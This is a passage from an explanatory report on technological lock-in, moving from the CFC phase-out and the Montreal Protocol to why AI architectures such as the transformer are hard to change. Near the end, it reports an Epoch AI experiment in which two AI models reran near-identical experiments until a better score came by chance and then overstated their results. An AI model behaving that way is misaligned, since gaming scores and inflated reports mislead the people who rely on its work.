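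Refrigerator makers designed compressors and lubricants around particular CFCs, and electronics factories designed their cleaning routines around them. By the 1980s, owners had billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed a continuing supply of CFCs. This was infrastructural and skill lock-in, but it was milder than coal's because refrigerators wear out much sooner than power plants.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. CFCs don't break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy a great many molecules of ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

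DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy, describes how the company asked the government to wait two or three years for better science. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat. It also estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

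Spray cans were the first use of CFCs to be cut because pumps and roll-on deodorants could easily replace them. The consumer products company Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in 1975, before any national rule. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays from 1978, and Canada and a few European countries did the same. DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, while their European competitors went on selling. The ban also left the industry with more factories than it needed, which kept CFC prices low for a decade.

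Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder. Swapping a CFC's chlorine atoms for hydrogen gives a similar molecule that does less harm to ozone. CFC-12, the usual coolant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which does not harm ozone. Chemists had known about such molecules since the 1930s, but companies still had to learn how to make them cheaply, test whether they were toxic and redesign equipment to use them.

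Several companies began looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would choose to pay that. American industry had blocked a 1980 proposal to freeze the remaining uses of CFCs, the new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%.

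In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted. Researchers firmly tied this ozone hole to CFCs only after governments had signed the treaty in September 1987. The negotiators therefore faced the Collingridge dilemma, and acted with strong grounds to suspect CFCs but no proof.

### How the treaty works

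The 1987 targets were modest. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998. Countries agreed to much stricter targets at later meetings.

| Agreement | Main change |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Rich countries cut CFCs by 50% by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Rich countries end CFCs by 2000; a fund helps poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Rich countries end CFCs by 1996; limits on HCFCs begin |
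| Kigali, 2016 | Countries cut HFCs by 80–85%, on dates between 2036 and 2047 |

With cuts scheduled in advance, a chemical company knew roughly how much of its old market would be left each year and could plan a new factory. The treaty also limited trade, to discourage countries from staying out and selling CFCs to everyone else. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and the treaty included a threat to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs, so each country that joined shrank the market open to those outside. This is the same pull towards the majority as on Arthur's island of drivers, but the treaty's negotiators created it on purpose.

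Panels of scientists and engineers report to members at least every four years. Members can then vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The change binds every member without each parliament having to ratify it, so the schedule can be tightened quickly. Adding a chemical is slower because it needs a formal amendment, which each country must accept for itself.

Poorer countries got ten extra years. Rich countries had used more than 80% of the CFCs, so poorer ones still had little reason to join, and China and India stayed out at first. Both joined after the London meeting set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. The fund is still running. During the latest budget negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that experts put its needs for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 members settled on only $695 million,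 nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

### Did the treaty cause the research?

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared modelled CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had made a real difference. Many other accounts hold that it succeeded because substitutes were already available. That explanation is consistent with economic theory, since Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that large groups of countries will keep to an agreement only when cutting pollution is cheap, in which case they would have done most of it anyway.

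*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) measured research on CFC substitutes by searching 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of 14 chemicals that experts considered the most likely replacements. It compared the number of patents and articles naming them with the number naming chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial uses and nothing to do with ozone. From a list of 171 such chemicals, Dugoua chose the 28 whose counts had moved most like those of the substitutes before 1987.

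Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. Between 1988 and 1992, its yearly count rose by about 21 more than that of the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400%. Scientific articles rose by more than 500%. The difference became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles.

Those figures are probably too high, because about 40% of the patents name more than one substitute and the method counts them once for each. At 21 extra patents a year for each of 14 chemicals, the total would be 294. Dugoua's second method counts each patent once and compares the substitutes as a group with a weighted mix of other chemicals that had followed the same path before the treaty. It gives 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135%, and a 177% increase in articles.

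The timing of the patents is evidence against the idea that companies had already developed substitutes in secret. A company with a secret invention would have hurried to patent it before a competitor did once the treaty made it valuable, but monthly patent counts rose only gradually after September 1987. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87% had never done so before, and they produced 43% of the patents. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, did file a few patents within weeks of the treaty that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start in some areas.

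The study cannot separate the effect of the text signed in Montreal from the effects of the London and Copenhagen agreements and the national laws that carried them out. Alarming news about ozone might also have prompted research by itself, and the main comparison cannot rule this out because the news did not concern the comparison chemicals. Dugoua partly tested this by looking at six substitutes with only industrial uses, where public opinion should matter little. Patents for almost all of them also rose sharply. Some companies may still have expected strict national laws even without a treaty. But the 1974 warning and the aerosol ban had led to almost no patents on these chemicals in over a decade, so publicity and a rule for one easily replaced use were not enough.

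Dugoua's explanation is also a response to Barrett's theory. The first cuts were cheap because companies could make them by recycling and wasting less. But the cuts were binding, so companies also began research on the uses in which CFCs were expensive to replace. That research lowered the expected cost of a full ban, and in 1990 governments agreed to a ban that had not been possible in 1987.

### Why DuPont changed sides

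DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986, a year before the treaty. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont later described this decision as voluntary and based on the science.

Maxwell and Briscoe think money had more to do with it. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with low profits. Substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

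The high price of the new chemicals was less of an obstacle than it sounds because coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's price. Suppose a refrigerator sells for $500 and holds 200 grams of coolant at $2 a kilogram, or 40 cents' worth. Coolant that cost ten times as much would come to $4, raising the refrigerator's price by less than 1%. A manufacturer acting alone still had no reason to pay more, because customers could not see the benefit. Once nobody could buy CFCs, every manufacturer paid the extra cost and hardly anyone noticed. The rule gave the new chemicals a protected niche without a subsidy.

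The profit account is convincing, but it doesn't explain the timing. DuPont had the same laboratories and poor profits in 1981, when it abandoned its research on substitutes. By 1986 the ozone hole had made strict American regulation likely, and the company had already seen the effects of a ban that applied only to American producers. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would not gain from it. A global limit was better for DuPont than a national one, and the same consideration applies to proposed agreements among AI companies.

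DuPont's profits were also less certain than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to ways of making circuit boards that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for its new solvent. DuPont thus lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set an end date for HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40% of future demand.

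Unruh's view that escaping lock-in takes an outside force holds up fairly well here. Atmospheric chemists, regulators and environmental groups pushed for the change, and none of them had money tied up in CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, then joined them, which no large coal company did in Britain. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so stopping could not ruin it. The substitutes also came from the same branch of chemistry and went to many of the same customers, so its chemists' experience was still useful. A coal company has no such advantage in making wind turbines.

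### HFCs and the cost of a narrow rule

The same advantage drew producers towards the most similar chemicals that the treaty allowed. HCFCs still did some harm to ozone, so the treaty's members began limiting them in 1992. HFCs contain no chlorine, and the treaty did not limit them, although they are powerful greenhouse gases. In the early 1990s car makers were already moving to one of them, HFC-134a, and some of their executives doubted that it would remain acceptable.

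By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, a rate that doubles it every five to seven years. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) puts HFC emissions in 2020 at the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 180 coal plants like Ratcliffe would emit in a year. Without new limits, HFC emissions would have almost tripled by 2050.

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs. The amendment should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and 175 of the 198 members have ratified it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Manufacturers that had redesigned equipment for HCFCs and then for HFCs now have to redesign it again.

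Governments could quite possibly have avoided the detour through HFCs for household refrigerators. In 1993 a German company began selling models cooled by isobutane, which does little harm to either ozone or the climate, and most new refrigerators now use it. Isobutane is flammable, so it was a much harder choice for cars and large buildings. DuPont also warned Congress that even the prospect of limits on substitutes would discourage investment and keep CFCs in use for longer. The warning was self-interested but has some force, because a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the climate about eight times as much as a kilogram of HFC-134a. HFCs were better than CFCs for both ozone and the climate, but governments made a mistake by leaving them without any limit for a quarter of a century after their effect on the climate was known.

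The treaty also does not limit CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that hardly any escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that emissions of some of these chemicals are higher than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites research suggesting that such leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives 2040 as the expected recovery date for most of the world and 2066 for the Antarctic under current policies.

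### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Treaty members report their own production, so a government can miss an illegal factory or leave it out. Atmospheric measurements provide a separate check. The concentration of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to blow foam, should have declined steadily after the worldwide phase-out in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that the decline had slowed sharply, and that emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and foam could not explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

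Investigators from an environmental group found foam makers in China who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

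Verification worked, but the warning took six years and depended partly on luck, because the stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind of the factories. Nobody has established where the rest of the increase came from. India, much of Africa and South America have few stations that could detect a similar source.

The size of the ozone hole is a poor guide to whether countries are keeping to the treaty, because it varies so much with the weather from year to year. The hole was small in 2025, but in September 2026 it reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). American government scientists attributed the increase to the weather and still consider the long-term recovery on track. Checking compliance requires measuring the chemicals themselves.

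Countries' reports also still do not account for all the HFC-23 in the air. This very strong greenhouse gas forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. At their November 2026 meeting, members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. Two months earlier, the WMO had warned that the existing network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

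## Transformers, chips and skills: how hard is it to change an AI architecture?

DuPont could give up CFCs partly because their replacements came from the same branch of chemistry, so its chemists' experience kept its value. How quickly an AI design can change likewise depends largely on whether existing chips and skills keep their value. An AI model's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the way information flows between them. Nearly every leading language model uses the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, or a modified version of it. Engineers have since replaced large parts of the original design, sometimes within months of a new idea appearing, but almost all the replacements run on the same chips.

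### What a transformer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A transformer passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually dozens. Each layer has two main parts, called attention and feed-forward.

Attention moves information between tokens. The model multiplies each token's list by three tables of learned numbers, which gives a query, a key and a value. It scores every query against every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives each token a weighted average of the values. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", this is how the list for "it" can pick up information from the list for "trophy". The formula is

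Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each token, d is the length of a row, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

The feed-forward part handles each token separately. The model multiplies the token's list of numbers by one large table, sets most of the negative results to roughly zero, and multiplies the result by another table.

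Nearly all of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which multiplies one table of numbers by another. Scoring 1,000 queries against 1,000 keys, each 1,000 numbers long, takes a billion multiplications, none of which depends on another. The recurrent networks that transformers displaced read text one token at a time and update a memory as they go. With a memory of 1,000 numbers, they also need about a billion multiplications for 1,000 tokens, but they must finish each token before starting the next. Hardware that does 10 million multiplications at once would need 100 rounds for the transformer and at least 1,000 for the recurrent network. Engineers can use some of the idle capacity by training on many texts at once, but each text still takes 1,000 rounds.

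Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of attention scores a transformer computes. The model also has to store the keys and values of everything it has read. For a model with 70 billion learned numbers and a text of a million tokens, this takes about 320 gigabytes, more than most hardware can hold, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

### The hardware lottery

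Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors did calculations mostly one after another, so the networks stayed too small to be useful. Graphics chips, or GPUs, do thousands of calculations at once because they were built to work out the colour of every pixel in a video game. In 2012 Google trained a network on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while AlexNet, the program that won that year's main image-recognition contest, needed only two GPUs.

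As with the Navy's reactor, someone else had already paid to develop the machine that AI researchers came to rely on.

*The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 paper on the dominance of one design, points out that the argument does not imply another method would have been better. It also describes a subtler effect, in which hardware determines which ideas become cheap and convenient enough for many people to work on. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, arguing that the transformer learns inefficiently from each example, but that this is hard to see because GPUs let it process so many.

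The opposing view comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" is that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On this view, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) won on merit. Hooker and Sutton agree that deep learning suited the available machines. They disagree about whether another method would have worked just as well on a different kind of machine, given equal investment. Nobody has built that machine at scale, so the evidence is missing for the same reason that it is missing for steam cars and gas-cooled reactors.

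### Four kinds of increasing return

The hardware lottery explains how GPUs and neural networks came together. Arthur's increasing returns explain why the two have become harder to separate, and these returns work differently for chips, software, people and benchmarks.

Chip makers responded to deep learning by making matrix multiplication even faster. Google began using its own chip for this purpose in 2015, and in 2017 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, added special units for it to its GPUs. Two Google DeepMind engineers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, point out in the blog Computer Architecture Today that much of the gain came from rounding. Neural networks work well even with numbers of only a few digits, so a chip can do far more multiplications with the same circuits. Researchers now routinely rewrite problems as chains of matrix multiplications, because problems in that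 form immediately benefit from decades of engineering. Each generation of chips therefore works best for the methods that were popular when engineers designed it.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg think this leads people to neglect better algorithms. Hardware became about 30,000 times faster between the 1980s and 2020. A single data structure, the k-d tree, sped up the search for similar items in a database by a comparable factor.

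The software advantage belongs mostly to Nvidia. Its CUDA system, which dates from 2007, lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips and includes ready-made code and debugging tools. Companies have since written millions of lines of code on top of it. The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports that internal Amazon documents once described CUDA as a major obstacle to adoption of the company's own AI chips. Nvidia's competitor AMD (2026) similarly says that writing in CUDA used to mean choosing which hardware the code would run on.

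CUDA ties people to Nvidia more than to an architecture. It also runs recurrent networks, and its flexibility let researchers try neural networks on graphics chips in the first place. If rivals ended Nvidia's dominance, the most likely result would be cheaper transformers on more kinds of chip. Higher-level libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow do favour particular architectures. They automatically work out how to adjust a network's learned numbers during training when a new design uses standard operations, but a researcher who needs an unusual operation may have to write and tune low-level chip code first.

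Trained people are the third advantage. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe how researchers have built up skills and intuitions for getting neural networks to work. The transformer made these skills more portable. Specialists in images and specialists in language used to work with different architectures and had trouble following each other's papers, but now they can read them and borrow from them. Fishman and Hancox-Li count this as a benefit, but it also makes transformers harder to leave. Besides having to adjust, as typists did for a few weeks when they switched keyboards, a researcher who leaves transformers loses colleagues to borrow from.

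Benchmarks and publication add a fourth obstacle to changing an architecture. Researchers get credit for beating the best published score, and they put more effort and computing power into their own method than into the older ones they compare it with. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite metric learning, the study of how to measure similarity between items. Later researchers found that the field had made very little progress in more than a decade, once they allowed for the growth in computing power.

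Researchers rarely go back and give an older design the same treatment as its successor, but in 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues did this for image recognition. They retrained ResNet-50, a 2015 network without attention, using the methods used for transformers, and its accuracy on the standard test rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Borrowing some of the transformer's layout raised it to 82.0%, slightly above the 81.3% of a comparable transformer. So about half of the transformer's apparent lead had come from better training, which either design could use. The result is evidence that benchmark scores can make a rival design look worse than it is. However, one team could find this out with ordinary GPUs because the older network also consists of operations that GPUs do well.

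Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the "switching cost" is "extremely high" because a new approach lacks these advantages. Missing software makes it more expensive to build, missing intuition makes it more frustrating, and missing excitement makes it less likely to bring rewards. Every decision to continue with neural networks also makes the next such decision easier. They argue that the only way to find out whether an alternative would be better is to invest a similar amount of time and energy in it.

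High switching costs cannot explain one of Fishman and Hancox-Li's own examples. Biological neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together, while artificial neurons add first. They say that copying the biological version would often take a change to a single line of code, yet few people do it. They attribute this to researchers' lack of interest in imitating brains, but researchers may also have tried the change and seen little benefit. Low use of an alternative is therefore weak evidence of lock-in by itself.

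### Has AI research narrowed?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022), which first appeared in 2020, is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on research. It cites Cowan's work on reactors as a warning and examines whether AI was heading the same way. The team started with 1.84 million papers from a large public archive, up to August 2020, and picked out those on AI. A program sorted the words in the papers' abstracts into 750 topics, and the team removed the uninformative ones.

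They used three measures of diversity, because the word can mean different things. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. Suppose a field has two topics that are 0.8 apart. If each has half the papers, the Rao–Stirling score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If one grows to 90% of the papers, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.072, while the Weitzman measure stays the same.

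Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and then stalled from 2017. The result held up under different ways of selecting papers and sorting topics, and in some of those checks diversity fell. This supports a more modest answer to the title's question than people sometimes give, which is that AI research became more varied for about five years and then stopped in the year the transformer appeared.

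Research involving companies was less diverse on every measure in repeated comparisons of 1,000 company papers with 1,000 others. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and GPU performance, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how much each published. This evidence is weaker, because the gap between companies and others was statistically significant in only five of eighteen calculations. The organisations with the least diverse research included Stanford and MIT as well as Google and Microsoft.

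The newest figures come from Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), who analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. They measured how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers overlapped. The overlap hardly changed in mathematics and physics, but computer science papers became more alike each year at a nearly constant rate. This trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to the whole discipline converging on deep learning and generative AI.

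That is a fair reading, but the figure covers all of computer science, so it would rise as AI's share of papers grew, even if AI research were not narrowing. If that share went from 20% to 50%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would go from 4% to 25%.

Conference papers show a similar pattern. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows five conferences from 2017 to 2025. At one that specialises in language, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, previously the leading subject, peaked around 2019 and then flattened. Smaller subjects such as grammar correction stayed about the same size while the conference grew. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which divides AI research into 150 topics, also suggests that deep learning has overshadowed the other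 topics.

All of these studies count work by subject. A program that compares vocabulary will rate a paper on transformers for medical scans as quite different from one on transformers for legal contracts, although they share an architecture. But it will rate a paper proposing a replacement for the attention mechanism as similar to other papers on language models, because they use the same terms. The studies support the claim that research interest and money have concentrated, but they can't show whether architectures have stopped changing.

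### The parts that changed quickly

The models themselves are better evidence on that question, and they have changed a great deal.

The most widespread change is the mixture of experts. It splits a feed-forward part into many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The idea dates from 1991. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion learned numbers but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, not counting earlier experiments. By Dubach's count, more than 60% of the leading models released in 2025 used a mixture of experts.

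Linear attention is a deeper change, because it alters attention itself. Ordinary attention multiplies Q by Kᵀ first, which produces a score for every pair of tokens. Linear attention removes the softmax step, so the model can multiply Kᵀ by V first, which produces a summary whose size does not depend on the length of the text. For 100,000 tokens and rows of 1,000 numbers, ordinary attention takes about 20 trillion multiplications and linear attention about 200 billion. But a summary of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so the model may fail to recall an exact name or number. State-space models, the best known of which is Mamba, also keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each token.

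Companies therefore combine layers that need less computation with a few ordinary ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. On the figures above, this would cut the computation needed for attention by about three quarters.

| Change | What it alters | Example | Reported effect | Ordinary AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
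| Mixture of experts | Feed-forward part | DeepSeek-V3 | 37 of 671 billion learned numbers in use per token | Yes |
| Linear attention | Most attention layers | Qwen3-Next | One full attention layer in four | Yes |
| State-space layers | Most attention layers | Jamba | Three times the output of Mixtral, an all-attention model | Yes |
| State-space layers | Most attention layers | Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | Ten times the output, at a half to a third of the delay | Yes |
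| Diffusion | Order in which the model writes | Gemini Diffusion | 1,479 tokens a second | Yes |
| Spiking networks | Almost everything | Intel's Hala Point | Research machine | No |

The performance figures for the language models come from Dubach, who gathered them mostly from the developers, so they probably show each design at its best. The dates are more informative. The Mamba paper appeared in December 2023, and in March 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. The kind of linear attention used in Qwen3-Next went from research paper to product in about nine months. Changes to a power station or a coolant took many times longer.

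These alternatives spread after their designers adapted them to the chips. The first version of Mamba relied on a step-by-step calculation that GPUs do less efficiently than matrix multiplication. In 2024 its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, proved that a closely related design is mathematically a form of attention, which let them rewrite it as matrix multiplication. The new layer ran two to eight times as fast as the original. This is an example of the hardware lottery, in which designs that suit existing chips have an advantage, but it also shows that researchers can sometimes rework a design to suit those chips.

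The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model, released in June 2025, mostly from linear attention, but went back to full attention for M2 a few months later. Its engineers explained that the software for linear attention was less mature and that weaknesses in complicated reasoning had been hard to detect on standard tests, both problems that Fishman and Hancox-Li would have expected.

Researchers are still finding new combinations in smaller models. Duggal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Lattice Language Models*, added to every layer a memory that persists from one token to the next. In a model with 406 million learned numbers, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 15.41 to 14.40. The memory also improved models built from Mamba and linear-attention layers. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 1,600 times larger, and many ideas that work in small models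 fail in larger ones. But a university group could run this experiment on standard equipment, as it could for recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times.

Full attention has not disappeared, and there may be a mathematical reason. Josh Alman and Hantao Yu proved that, if a conjecture about computation is true, there are tasks that every faster substitute must do less well. The largest American companies keep the layers of their best models secret, so the table can't show how far they have moved away from full attention. When Dubach wrote, a survey of the top ten models on each major benchmark had found that all of them had a transformer at their core.

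### Different machines, and machines for one design

Spiking neural networks could save a great deal of energy because their artificial neurons, like real ones, stay silent until their inputs change. Researchers have known about them since the 1990s, but they never caught on. Fishman and Hancox-Li think this is largely because standard hardware runs these networks badly. A GPU is efficient when all its circuits do the same thing at the same time, but a spiking network is mostly idle.

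A few companies have built "neuromorphic" chips, which are designed to run spiking networks. In 2024 Intel installed Hala Point, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, at an American national laboratory. But no spiking network competes with the leading language models, so nobody has a commercial reason to order the chips in quantity, and without the chips few researchers work on the networks. Solar cells overcame a similar problem because early buyers paid a high price for them. The closest equivalent to those buyers for neuromorphic chips is the market for small devices and robots, where power is scarce.

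Even people who expect new kinds of chips to win still design for the current ones first. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* proposes a model whose parts communicate only with their neighbours. The design is a bet that future chips will suit it, but it was also made to train efficiently on GPUs. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe options between GPUs and entirely new hardware, such as chips that look up stored answers instead of multiplying, and networks that send each input down a branching tree instead of through a large table. They would like chip makers to make today's leading chips more general, so that future methods can run on them.

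Some start-ups are doing the reverse. In June 2024 the American company Etched announced $120 million of investment and Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers and cannot run recurrent or convolutional networks. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would produce 500,000 tokens a second from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with about 23,000 for eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

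The claims were the company's own, but they indicate how such a chip would affect competition. A new recurrent design that ran three times as fast as a transformer on Nvidia's chips, producing 69,000 tokens a second, would be the obvious choice on a GPU, but it would be seven times slower than a transformer on Sohu. The chip would make it harder for any rival architecture to compete, even though the transformer itself would be no better at its job.

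It would also create owners with a stake in keeping transformers in use. Etched's chief executive said at the time that the company would die if transformers went away. Its position is like that of a pipeline owner, whose equipment has no other use.

The Canadian start-up Taalas went further in February 2026 with a chip that has a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently wired into it. The company said the chip produced about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Each chip is tied to one model, but Taalas says it needs only about two months to turn a finished model into a chip. Specialised equipment entrenches a design when it is expensive and lasts a long time. If Taalas can replace its chips cheaply and often, the lock-in would lie in the factories and the models people chose to wire in, and would be weaker than Sohu's.

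### Do AI agents make switching easier?

Unlike coal plants, which did not help their owners design wind turbines, AI models can now write the software that a rival architecture would need. That could weaken the lock-in that comes from software and trained people.

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and came to regret its many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust, a language that rules out most such errors. Sumner writes that the choice of language was "a one-way decision" until very recently. He estimated that a small team would need a full year for the rewrite, during which it could fix nothing else. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude did the work in 11 days under his supervision.

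How far this result extends depends on how the rewrite was done. Sumner spent about three hours agreeing with Claude on how to translate each pattern. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and two others looked for faults in the translation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went to passing Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in.

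Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, put the cost at around $165,000 at public prices and noted that Anthropic's own coding product has used the new version since June. Four engineers paid $250,000 each would have cost $1 million. Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models, but anyone can inspect the code. The software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, wrote that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not.

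Moving AI software from Nvidia's chips to a competitor's is a similar job, because the new version's results can be checked against the original's. The start-up Infinity told reporters that its agents had rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours. Zuhair, in *The "Famous" Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA's CUDA Backend*, describes a user who moved a piece of CUDA code to AMD's system in half an hour, and warns that harder pieces may be less smooth to move. In *AgentKernelArena*, AMD researchers Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this work because most of the public evidence consisted of hand-picked demonstrations on a single piece of code.

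AI software has to be fast as well as correct, and The Next Web quotes two specialists who think checking and tuning remain the bottleneck. One of them, Chris Lattner, calls the excitement "very overblown". A chip executive interviewed for the same article thinks CUDA no longer matters for running finished models, where buyers care most about cost. Nvidia says developers use its libraries more each year, and it uses agents to extend CUDA faster.

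Agents need chips as well. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reports that AMD's engineers lack reliable groups of GPUs for testing their software, which limits what they can get out of coding agents. AMD is also at a disadvantage because models learn from public code, and far more of that code is written for Nvidia's chips. The company has responded with add-ons that give Claude and other coding assistants its engineers' knowledge. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies across the software industry, with control of the necessary equipment and knowledge mattering more as AI systems do more to shape how people produce software.

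Designing a new method differs from translating an old one because no test suite exists for it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a way of improving a trained model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and apparently recombined older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their reports overstated the results.

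Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method also failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as coming up with one. The experiment covered one problem, which concerned a training method rather than an architecture. Epoch AI notes that progress has been very fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from different tests and attributes the agents' failures to a lack of creativity and judgment.

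Agents do much better at refining an existing design. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* recounts how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a small language model he had already tuned by hand. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11%. Google's AlphaEvolve system sped up a calculation inside Gemini by 23%, which shortened the model's training by 1%.

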